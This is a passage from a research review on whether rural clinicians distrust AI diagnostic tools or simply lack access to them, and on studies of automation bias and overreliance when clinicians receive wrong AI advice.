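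This comparison has an advantage over the others because everyone worked for one organisation that offers fairly consistent access to technology and support. It is still weak evidence that no difference exists. Vimalananda and colleagues treated the comparison as exploratory and ran no formal statistical tests. Only 17% of the clinicians they contacted replied, and more than four-fifths of those described themselves as early adopters of technology, so urban and rural sceptics alike may have ignored the invitation.

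One British study hints in the other direction. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that GPs in smaller practices were more likely to expect AI to increase errors. This result concerns practice size rather than location, and although many village practices are small, so are some in cities.

The evidence of distrust is clearer for rural patients than for rural clinicians. In *Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens*, rural respondents reported less trust in AI diagnoses than urban respondents did, with average scores of 3.63 and 3.38 on a scale where lower numbers mean more trust. The gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the groups' scores overlapped heavily. The two groups trusted physicians' diagnoses about equally, which suggests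 that the rural respondents were not simply more suspicious of medicine.

Many rural patients may have too little experience with AI to trust or distrust it. *Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, a Polish study that also covered small towns, found that 48% of patients had heard of AI in health care and only 12.7% had direct experience with it. Education predicted their attitudes much better than place of residence did.

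Patients' doubts can affect what clinicians do. In Saxony, GPs who did not use AI worried more than those who did about whether patients would accept it. But a doctor who avoids using AI in a consultation so as not to upset a patient may have no doubts about the software herself. Researchers should therefore not use patients' answers to make up for missing data on clinicians.

Two studies are counterexamples to the idea that rural health workers generally distrust AI, though neither compared rural with urban workers. In interviews that Chinasa Okolo and colleagues published in 2021, community health workers in rural India knew little about AI but trusted it highly. These workers have much less training than a nurse practitioner, and the interviews took place before language models became common. In the other study, clinicians in Pinggu praised Brilliant Doctor but rarely used it.

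### Distrust or lack of access

Clinicians can use AI only if they have access to it, so the share who use it is the share with access multiplied by the share of clinicians with access who choose to use it.

Suppose 80% of urban clinicians and 50% of rural ones have access to a diagnostic panel, and 60% of those with access use it in both groups. Then 48% of all urban clinicians and 30% of all rural ones use the panel, a gap of 18 percentage points, even though both groups are equally willing to use it. Distrust would lower the 60% rate among rural clinicians with access, but a survey that reports only total use cannot show whether that rate is lower.

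In US hospitals, much of the gap seems to come from organisation and money. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals in 2025. They estimated that, with other characteristics held constant, the probability of using predictive AI was 24 percentage points higher for hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 21 points higher for those with the market-leading record software. It was 13 points higher for hospitals with operating margins in the top fifth than for the rest.

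Urban location made almost no difference once the analysis included these characteristics (−0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −4.1 to 3.7). If distrust among rural staff were keeping AI out of hospitals, one would expect rural hospitals to lag behind otherwise similar urban ones, but by this estimate they did not.

However, the analysis also included critical access status, a US category for very small hospitals that are mostly far from any other. These hospitals were 8.2 points less likely to use predictive AI, so the estimate for critical access status probably includes some of the disadvantage of remoteness that would otherwise appear under location. They were also 3.1 points less likely to use generative AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Distrust might explain part of the 8.2-point gap, but so might a shortage of technical staff. Richwine and colleagues could not separate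 the two because they had no measure of trust.

Distrust could also reduce access. If doctors tell a hospital's managers that they will ignore a sepsis alert, the managers may decide not to buy it, and a survey would then count the hospital as having no AI. The regression cannot rule this out, but it provides no evidence that such objections are more common in rural hospitals than in comparable urban ones.

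Among the GPs in Saxony, Werner and colleagues found that not knowing of any suitable AI applications was a more common barrier (55%) than concerns about reliability (43%). Users and non-users also differed most in their knowledge of applications. Non-users had more legal concerns too, but that difference was smaller, and Werner and colleagues reported no significant difference in concerns about reliability. People learn about software by using it, so ignorance may be partly a result of non-use. These figures cover all the GPs, few of whom were rural.

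Low use of AI among GPs in British villages is harder to explain by access alone. Kharko and colleagues asked about ChatGPT, Bing AI and Bard, which a GP with an internet connection could try without waiting for an employer to buy anything. Village GPs were less than half as likely as those in the largest cities to have used such tools. Distrust is one possible reason. Another is that GPs in small practices have fewer colleagues who might show them what a chatbot can do. Employer training did little to make up for this, since 95% of the GPs whom Blease and colleagues surveyed a year later had received none.

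Clinicians in poorer countries can face more basic barriers to access. *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Diagnosis in Congolese Hospitals*, a literature review, describes frequent equipment breakdowns and a lack of maintenance. It cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of African hospitals have integrated AI. In hospitals that have not, a clinician's trust in AI can have little effect on whether she uses it.

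### The Gansu study

In *Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied why doctors in western China use AI-based CDS less than doctors in the richer east. In January 2024, they surveyed health professionals and medical students in Gansu, the country's poorest province, and received 166 valid responses.

Most respondents were in Lanzhou, the provincial capital, so the study mainly covers a city in a poor region, not rural practice. The paper is also inconsistent about its sample. The methods section lists four hospitals, including a county hospital, but the limitations section mentions one hospital and one medical school.

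The questionnaire covered seven factors that might affect willingness to use AI:

- perceived usefulness
- ease of use
- social influence
- initial trust in a new technology
- trust in the system's reliability and accuracy
- perceived risk
- the threat to doctors' autonomy or jobs

When Zhu and colleagues tested the factors one at a time, none clearly distinguished willing respondents from unwilling ones. When they put all seven into a logistic regression, which estimates each factor's separate contribution to a yes-or-no outcome, only social influence predicted willingness (p = 0.027), and neither measure of trust did.

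The result for social influence is weaker than it looks. If none of the seven factors mattered and the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one p-value that low about 17% of the time (1 − 0.973⁷). The interviews provide some support, because doctors said they would quickly take up AI if their colleagues did. The six other results don't show that trust is irrelevant, because 166 responses is a small sample for separating the effects of seven factors that probably overlap.

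The 16 interviews, at a teaching hospital in Lanzhou, gave a simpler explanation. Few respondents had seen the AI-based CDS whose usefulness and reliability they were rating. Most of the practitioners had learned about it from the internet and other outside sources, not from their hospital, which had deployed very little of it. Medical students heard about AI in class but were not taught to use it. One doctor explained the lack of worry about legal liability in the same way, saying that people could hardly develop concerns about a system they did not know.

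Some interviewees thought a computer could not match a doctor because it could not take account of a patient's psychology. Several worried about power cuts and network failures, probably because a construction crew had cut the hospital's optical fibre the year before and left staff unable to retrieve registrations or prescribe medicine. This worry was more about the hospital's connection than the quality of AI advice.

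Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was that administrators had not bought the technology or trained people to use it, and that the usual adoption factors may be irrelevant where potential users barely know a technology exists. The conclusion about access is persuasive, but the one about adoption models goes too far, because UTAUT covers missing software under facilitating conditions, a factor the questionnaire left out.

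Zhu and colleagues also argue that Lanzhou is the best case in Gansu, so their findings on limited adoption should apply to the rest of the province. This is reasonable for access, since a township clinic is unlikely to have software that the leading hospitals lack unless the government installs it, as it did in Pinggu. The argument is less reasonable for attitudes, because a doctor who works alone might value a second opinion more than a specialist in Lanzhou does, or might worry more about having nobody to check the AI's advice with.

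### When distrust is warranted

Even a tool that works equally well everywhere can deserve less trust in a rural clinic, because the share of its alarms that are true depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a sepsis alert detects 90% of patients who have sepsis and gives false alarms for 10% of those who do not. Suppose also that 10% of the patients it checks in a city emergency department have sepsis, compared with 1% in a rural clinic. Half of the alarms in the city would be true, but only about 8% of those in the rural clinic would be.

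| Out of 1,000 patients | City emergency department | Rural clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | 8% |

With *p* as the share of patients who have the disease, the calculation is:

share of alarms that are true = 0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

A nurse practitioner in the rural clinic is right to expect most alarms to be false. If she sent all 108 patients with an alarm to a hospital three hours away, only nine of them would have sepsis. But she would be wrong to dismiss the software altogether, because the absence of an alarm is more reassuring in her clinic than in the city. Only one of her 892 patients without an alarm has sepsis, compared with ten of 820 in the city.

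Some diseases are at least as common in rural areas as in cities. Leptospirosis, for example, may be more common among farmers than among city patients. If so, rural clinicians would have more reason than city clinicians to believe an AI alert for it, because more of their patients would have the disease.

The example assumes that the alert detects sepsis equally well in both places, which may be too optimistic. Brown and Davis explain that models often perform worse at a new site because its patients and care practices differ. The training data contain few rural patients and may omit exposures that matter in rural areas, so a model can have a good average score and still perform badly for a group that is scarce in its data. Widely used models for sepsis and hospital readmission have performed differently across facilities even within one health system.

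Testing a model on local patients would show whether this has happened, but published tests are rare. Brown and Davis searched for research on AI in rural US health care up to April 2025 and found 26 studies. Fourteen concerned predictive models, and only one of these tested its model on patients from a different geographic area. None of the 26 examined generative AI in a rural setting. Hospitals may run tests they never publish, and more studies may have appeared since. Still, a rural clinician who looks for evidence from a clinic like hers will often find none.

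Chang and colleagues report that, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 60% of rural and 75% of urban ones had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models on local data. The figure for independent hospitals was only 41%. The survey counted data from "your hospital or health system" as local, so a rural hospital could have answered yes based on tests that used mostly city patients.

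Small clinics also see too few cases to judge an alert's accuracy. If the invented clinic took a year to see its ten patients with sepsis, and the alert detected nine, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 56% to almost 100%, which is too wide to distinguish an excellent alert from a poor one. Several clinics could get a clearer answer by combining their records, if their patients were similar and someone had the time and skill to do the analysis.

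Clinicians also have reasons for caution other than accuracy. Their clinic may be unable to carry out the advice, as in Pinggu, or they may worry about legal liability. Vimalananda and colleagues found that 72% of the veterans' clinicians were moderately or very apprehensive about accountability and liability, and 69% about accuracy. In the UK survey, 44% of GPs did not know how using generative AI would affect their risk of legal action, and only 2% thought it would reduce the risk.

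A clinician with these worries may believe the advice is correct and still not act on it. A survey of willingness to use AI would not distinguish her reluctance from distrust, in the sense of expecting the software's advice to be misleading. She needs to know who is responsible if the advice is wrong and whether the clinic can carry it out, and better accuracy would not help her with either.

A rural clinician with no colleague to ask has reason to be cautious about AI advice, because nobody else is there to notice an error. She also has reason to want it, since the alternative is her own unaided judgement. Whether her distrust is mistaken depends on whether she or the tool makes fewer serious errors with patients like hers. In the Kenyan trial, physicians judged 92% of the red alerts they reviewed to be sound, so general distrust of the alerts would have been a mistake. However, those clinics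 were urban, and a rural clinician usually has no comparable figure for her own software.

### The Rural Health Transformation Program

US states are spending part of the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program on AI for rural health organisations, according to *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care", and Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicare and Medicaid programmes, has proposed AI avatars to connect these patients with mental health services.

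Zionts and Tahir cite several reports that found little evidence that AI improves access to care or patients' health in rural areas. Researchers have done too few rural studies to conclude that the tools fail, but the lack of evidence leaves states with little guidance on which tools to buy.

Zionts and Tahir interviewed people who disagreed about AI's value. A resident of Hot Springs, South Dakota, a city of about 3,400 people, feared that AI would make mistakes and wanted her health care to stay between her and her doctor. The head of technology at a rural Nebraska hospital said that AI was already saving clinicians time and reducing burnout. His view is evidence that at least one rural hospital welcomes AI, but it is a manager's view, and a tool that saves time may still give wrong clinical advice.

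If lack of access explains most of the rural gap, the programme could raise use quickly without changing anyone's trust in AI. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the programme could help critical access hospitals build the capacity to use AI. That capacity would have to include local testing, because a grant that pays only for software gives clinicians no better way to judge the software's advice. Zionts and Tahir report that it is unclear how well states will track the results of the technology they buy, or whether they will share those results.

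## When clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it adequately. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among users of CDS, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. The nurse practitioner makes an error of commission if she sends the farmer with leptospirosis home because the panel ranked influenza first, and an error of omission if she misses a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared. An experiment that shows advice on every case can measure only errors of commission.

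Overreliance means following wrong advice. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it carefully. But a clinician may also check wrong AI advice against everything she knows about the patient and still find it convincing. Another may accept advice without checking it and avoid a mistake because the advice happens to be right. Most experiments record people's answers but not how carefully they checked, so they measure overreliance and can only infer automation bias.

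### Why people defer to a machine

The simplest explanation is that people check less when a machine has already given an answer. The nurse practitioner might normally ask a feverish farmer about floodwater and livestock, but stop asking once the panel shows influenza. People also check less when it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The task was not medical, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users also defer more when advice is harder to verify. Advice is very hard to verify in a clinic that waits days for a leptospirosis test.

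A second explanation is anchoring, in which the first figure or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common measure of this pull, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the nurse practitioner puts the chance of leptospirosis at 20%, the panel's estimate is 70%, and she settles on 45%. She has moved 25 of a possible 50 points, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the panel, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. On average, people move about 30% of the way towards advice, though GPs in one study of AI cancer-risk estimates moved 54%. Moving halfway is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement, but it becomes a problem when people give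 poor advice the same weight.

The timing of AI advice seems to affect anchoring. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

Clinicians may also defer because they doubt their own knowledge. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, which found that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A nurse practitioner whose trust in the panel stays moderate all day could therefore reject its advice on a sore throat but follow it on an unfamiliar rash. TAM and UTAUT have no term for a clinician's confidence in her own diagnosis, so they cannot predict this difference.

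### Wrong advice before language models

Before most clinicians had used a language model, researchers had shown that wrong advice can mislead doctors. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate and many physicians, including radiologists, followed it repeatedly. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published further evidence of misdiagnosis in 2023.

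In a later experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure at a large academic medical centre. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, they chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions.

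### The trial in Pakistan

Physicians in a 2025 trial had more protection against wrong advice because they were trained in AI and free to ignore the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They took part in person or by video, and each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources.

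The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
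| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Besides the final diagnosis, the reasoning score gave physicians credit for plausible alternatives, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The scores also average all six cases, although the two groups received different advice in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would mean a gap of about 23 points on the cases with planted errors.

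Optional use makes the trial more like ordinary practice, where doctors decide whether to open a chatbot. It also allows adoption to be measured separately from its results. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Measuring only use would have made the two groups look equally successful, although one made far more mistakes.

The training rules out the explanation that the physicians did not know language models make errors. However, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

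The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, which makes its result harder to interpret than that of Jabbour and colleagues. Suppose physicians working alone would score 75% on a case, correct advice would raise this to 85%, and wrong advice would lower it to 62%. The groups would differ by 23 points, but only 13 of these would come from being misled, and the other 10 from missing out on correct advice. The trial's abstract attributes the whole gap to automation bias, which probably overstates the effect of that bias.

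Half of the advice in the affected group was wrong, far more than physicians would normally expect from ChatGPT. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but not how often it would do so at work. It also used written cases rather than rural consultations.

### Eight drug dispensers in Tanzania

The study closest to a rural setting is much smaller, and its participants were not physicians. In *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking*, Salim, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested eight dispensers from Tanzania's accredited drug shops. A US non-profit and Tanzania's drug regulator set up the accreditation programme to improve the quality and availability of medicines in rural areas and on the edges of towns. Patients often go to these privately owned shops before they go to a clinic. Dispensers learn to recognise basic illnesses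 but have limited medical training. All eight were women, and only two had heard of AI.

In November 2022, each dispenser read ten written cases on a tablet and chose one of four possible diagnoses for each. The tablet then showed a different diagnosis, labelled as an AI's, with no explanation. No AI was involved; a program had picked the diagnosis at random from the three that the dispenser had not chosen. She could keep her answer, switch to the one shown, or choose another. The interviewer, a medical doctor, then told her the "correct" answer.

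In the 80 decisions, dispensers kept their first answer 55 times, switched to the program's answer 20 times (25%) and chose a third diagnosis 5 times. One dispenser never switched to the program's answer, two switched once, two twice, one three times, one four times and one seven times. The rate for the dispenser who switched seven times is 80% in the paper's text but 70% in its table, and only 70% is consistent with the overall rate of 25%. Without her, the overall rate would have been 19% (13 of 70).

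Dispensers were more likely to switch answers on conditions they seldom saw, such as alcoholic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood after heavy drinking. This fits the idea that people defer when they doubt their own knowledge. The dispensers had good reason for doubt, because their first answers were right only 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The random program was right 27.5% of the time, so copying it every time would have made their results only slightly worse. The experiment was therefore a better measure of willingness to defer than of harm.

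Afterwards the dispensers rated the supposed AI 4.5 out of 5 for reliability. Their rating fairly reflected the rigged feedback they had received, rather than blind faith in a random program. Whatever the true diagnosis, the interviewer was meant to give the program's choice as the "correct" answer. Each dispenser therefore heard from a doctor, case after case, that the program was right and her first answer was wrong.

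The same feedback makes the 25% harder to judge. Salim and colleagues call it very high for a program that gave no reasons. But a dispenser who believed the doctor should have switched almost every time by the end. The researchers had expected some to do so, but none did consistently. The group rated the tool highly but kept their own answers in more than two-thirds of decisions, so the rating was a poor predictor of their behaviour.

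Salim and colleagues suggest that some dispensers may have wanted to prove themselves. The dispensers had also worked with the research team for a year, and some of the researchers belong to Elsa Health, a company that develops decision support for these shops. A sample of eight people is too small to separate these influences from the effect of the advice.

### Accurate tools and rare errors

Wrong advice causes little damage if it is rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model for examining lung tissue under the microscope. Eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model, at least four weeks apart. They were right in 91.7% of readings with the model and 83.2% without it.

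The trial produced 5,264 pairs of readings, so the number of errors fell from about 884 without the model to 437 with it. The model could have turned a correct reading into a wrong one in at most 8.3% of pairs, and the true share is lower if any pathologist misread the same case both times. The pathologists were specialists using a tool built for one narrow task, a setting very different from general rural practice.

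A low number of spoiled readings does not show that clinicians are good at catching errors. With *q* again as the share of cases in which the tool is right, let *h* be the share of the tool's errors on which the clinician's own answer is right, and *g* the chance that she gives up that answer. Then:

share of cases spoiled by wrong advice = (1 − q) × h × g

Suppose a clinician working alone would be right on 60% of the cases that the tool gets wrong, but abandons 40% of those right answers after seeing the tool's advice. The table shows how many cases she would get wrong because of the advice, for tools of different accuracy.

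| Tool's accuracy | Wrong advice in 1,000 cases | Clinician right by herself | Right answers she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 300 | 120 |
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 48 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 12 |

The clinician is equally easy to mislead in every row. The Pakistani trial resembles the first row because the researchers planted errors in half of one group's advice, while an excellent tool in a specialist department may resemble the last. Studies of these two situations can therefore report very different amounts of harm even if people respond to wrong advice in the same way. In practice, *g* might rise with the tool's accuracy, since people have less reason to check a tool that is almost always right.

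### Whether trust or attitudes predict overreliance

If adoption models can identify the clinicians who follow wrong advice, those clinicians should score differently on the models' questionnaires from clinicians who reject it. Testing this requires questionnaire answers and a record of reliance from the same people. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports both for 223 dermatologists, most of them reached through a German professional association. The dermatologists classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw an AI's opinion and could then revise their answers. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate but not which five images it had misclassified.

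The dermatologists were hard to persuade. They corrected only 139 of 1,384 wrong answers when the AI was right (a RAIR of 10%) and gave up 82 of 569 right answers when it was wrong (an RSR of 86%). Those who reported more trust followed the AI more in both situations. Each additional point on the five-point trust scale was associated with a RAIR about 5 percentage points higher and an RSR about 7 points lower. Doctors with higher trust scores were therefore easier to persuade but no better at telling good advice from bad.

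Trust was also a weak predictor. Küper and colleagues write that it explained 24% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but they appear to have reported correlations without squaring them. Their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The dermatologists rated their trust in the system just after using it, so their experience of following its advice may have influenced their ratings.

A better questionnaire might help somewhat in predicting reliance. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports on 146 people whose first triage decision differed from an AI's recommendation. Trust measured on the new scale correlated with reliance at 0.35, compared with 0.24 and 0.07 for two older scales. The new scale still leaves almost 90% of the variation in reliance unexplained, and the correlation does not distinguish reliance on correct advice from reliance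 on wrong advice.

Choudhury and colleagues measured participants' wish to use AI in clinical practice, which is closer to the outcome of an adoption model. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel and gave each 21 short primary care cases. Each case came with a language model's recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the right ones, although they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct.

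Participants who wanted to use AI more gave its recommendations higher trust ratings, but there was no clear sign that they were better or worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. However, the analysis compared trust ratings and did not test whether wanting to use AI more predicted accepting wrong advice. Trust ratings were an unreliable guide to behaviour. On average, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, yet they still accepted half of them.

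Attitudes were even less informative in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). In the study, 105 physicians recruited online treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI label described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians saw each result immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They also judged it more effective in the first group.

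Neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was clearly predicted how far they followed the labels. A modest effect could have gone undetected in this sample, and people with favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer errors in the annotation experiment reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The physicians' only information about the disease came from the labels and results, so it was reasonable for them to follow the labels at first.

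The error was hard to notice partly because following the labels produced evidence that seemed to support them. More of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug, so at those treatment rates about 65% of them would recover, compared with 48% of the others. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, but 118 other physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for one group and 47 for the other. Prompt feedback, which rural clinicians often lack, may not be enough to correct overreliance when the advice determines which results clinicians see.

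None of these three studies of clinicians measured perceived usefulness or perceived ease of use, so they cannot rule out a link between either one and overreliance. But ease of use may not be a good predictor, because the usual questionnaire items measure the effort of using a tool, not of checking its advice. If clinicians could accept a panel's advice with one click but had to phone the hospital to verify it, the panel would score well on ease of use and still encourage them to skip the call.

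### Experience and workload

Experience has a more consistent effect than attitudes, but even experienced clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who also trusted AI less.

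The best evidence from primary care comes from a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). It showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 GPs, trainee GPs and medical students in five regions. Participants diagnosed the images first without advice and then again, in a different order, with AI advice that they did not know was invented. The advice was wrong for three images.

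| Clinical experience | Right alone | Right with wrong advice | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 points |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 points |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 points |

When given wrong advice, the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's, although Hedman and colleagues conclude that the advice did not mislead them. These physicians still did best because they started from a higher level. The comparison is rough, as the group had only 34 physicians and only three images came with wrong advice.

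Participants changed 174 of their 322 right answers (54%) when the advice was wrong. Some of these changes were due to inconsistency, since participants also changed 9% of their right answers when the advice agreed with them. When the advice was right, they corrected 784 wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, so willingness to follow advice did far more good than harm with a tool that was right 86% of the time.

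Experience can also make clinicians resist good advice. In a study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists with more years in the field kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones. This is consistent with experience mainly increasing confidence. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathology experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on AI.

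The evidence on workload is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. Half of the estimates had a time limit. The experts abandoned correct estimates after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% range reported in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts gave the AI's figure more weight.

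In other experiments, time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it. The results may differ because reading advice also takes time. A doctor in Pinggu with a full waiting room might accept the first diagnosis on the screen, or never look at the screen. A survey question about workload would not show which of these the doctor did.

### What follows for a generalist working alone

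None of these experiments tested rural clinicians working alone with real patients, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Most plausibly, their risk of following wrong advice depends on how familiar they are with the illness. They are experienced and confident in treating coughs and sore throats, and will probably keep their own diagnosis even when the tool gives a different one that is correct. They have little confidence in diagnosing a disease they see once in five years, and no quick test or nearby colleague to help them check the tool's answer. The findings on self-doubt and on the effort of checking both suggest that they would follow its advice in such cases.

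Deferring could still be the better choice. Suppose 20 of her patients have unusual infections, and she would diagnose 6 of them correctly by herself. If the panel is right for 12, always following it doubles the number of correct diagnoses, though nobody catches the wrong advice for the other 8. If the panel learned from city records and is right for only 4, following it leaves her patients worse off than if she had relied on her own judgement. She would have little way of knowing which panel she had, because few of these patients return with a confirmed diagnosis.

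## What surveys of clinicians can and cannot measure

Most evidence on what clinicians think of AI comes from questionnaires, and errors can enter at several points between an item and a published conclusion. Suppose a rural health service sends a questionnaire to the 200 clinicians with access to its diagnostic panel. They rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "I find the panel useful in my job" and "I use the panel regularly". Eighty reply, and the two ratings correlate at 0.6. The service concludes that persuading clinicians that the panel is useful will make them use it more.

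That conclusion is justified only if the 80 clinicians who replied resemble the 120 who did not, know the panel well enough to judge it, and mean roughly the same thing by "regularly". The correlation must also come from their opinions and behaviour rather than from the way they fill in forms. Even then, cause and effect could be reversed, because clinicians who open the panel often may come to find it useful.

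### Who answers

If 80 of 200 clinicians reply to a survey and 60 of them agree that the panel is useful, the service can report 75% approval. Among all 200, the true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the others agree, to 90%, if all of them do. A reply rate of 40% would be good for this field. The surveys of GPs in Saxony and of clinicians in the US Veterans Health Administration had rates of 9.5% and 17%.

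Researchers can also narrow the sample on purpose. *Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system* (Choudhury, 2022) surveyed clinicians at a university hospital in Wisconsin about the Blood Utilization Calculator, software that recommends how many units of red blood cells to give a patient. Of the 273 clinicians who responded to an e-mail in 2021, 154 had never used the calculator, and the survey ended for them at that question. The analysis covers the other 119, four-fifths of whom were residents (doctors in specialist training).

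On five-point scales, users tended to disagree that the calculator put patients at risk (an average of 1.83) and to agree that it was easy to use (3.76). Choudhury combined usefulness and ease of use into a single measure of expectancy. Users with higher expectancy saw less risk (a path coefficient of −0.49), and those who saw less risk were more willing to use the calculator (−0.34).

More than half of the respondents (154 of 273) had not used the tool, and the study cannot show why. Some may never have ordered a transfusion, and some may not have known the calculator existed. Others may have looked at it and decided it was unsafe, and their answers matter most to a study of perceived risk. If the non-users had rated risk to patients at 3.5 on average, the average for all respondents would have been 2.8 instead of 1.83.

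Leaving out non-users can also change the relations between scores. Let *r* be the correlation between usefulness and intention among all clinicians, and let *u* be the spread of usefulness ratings among users divided by the spread among everyone. If clinicians became users because of how useful they thought the tool was, then:

correlation among users = ur ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.6, the correlation among users is only 0.33. The people with the lowest opinions have dropped out, so usefulness seems to matter less than it does. Selection can therefore make an adoption model look worse as well as better.

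Choudhury had a good reason for surveying only users, since people who have never worked with an AI tool may base their answers on news reports. The Gansu survey had this problem because few respondents had seen the software they were rating. A survey can include non-users and still avoid this problem by reporting their answers separately and asking them why they don't use the tool.

Favourable opinions in Wisconsin also did not mean that clinicians usually took the advice. Choudhury cites a 2018 study in which clinicians accepted only about 49% of the calculator's recommendations. Nobody can match the survey answers to those decisions, because the survey was anonymous and took place three years later. The 49% figure also does not show how many of the rejected recommendations were wrong.

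### The gap between intention and use

The outcome in the Wisconsin model was a single question about intention, which is common practice. In *Technology acceptance*, a meta-analysis of TAM research, Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007) found that most studies had modelled intention and its effect on self-reported use, and questioned whether this emphasis was justified. In *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010) reviewed studies that had examined actual use. Intention was likely to correlate with actual use, but perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use were less likely to. This weakens the practical case for TAM, because a manager who wants more people to use a tool would normally try to change those two beliefs.

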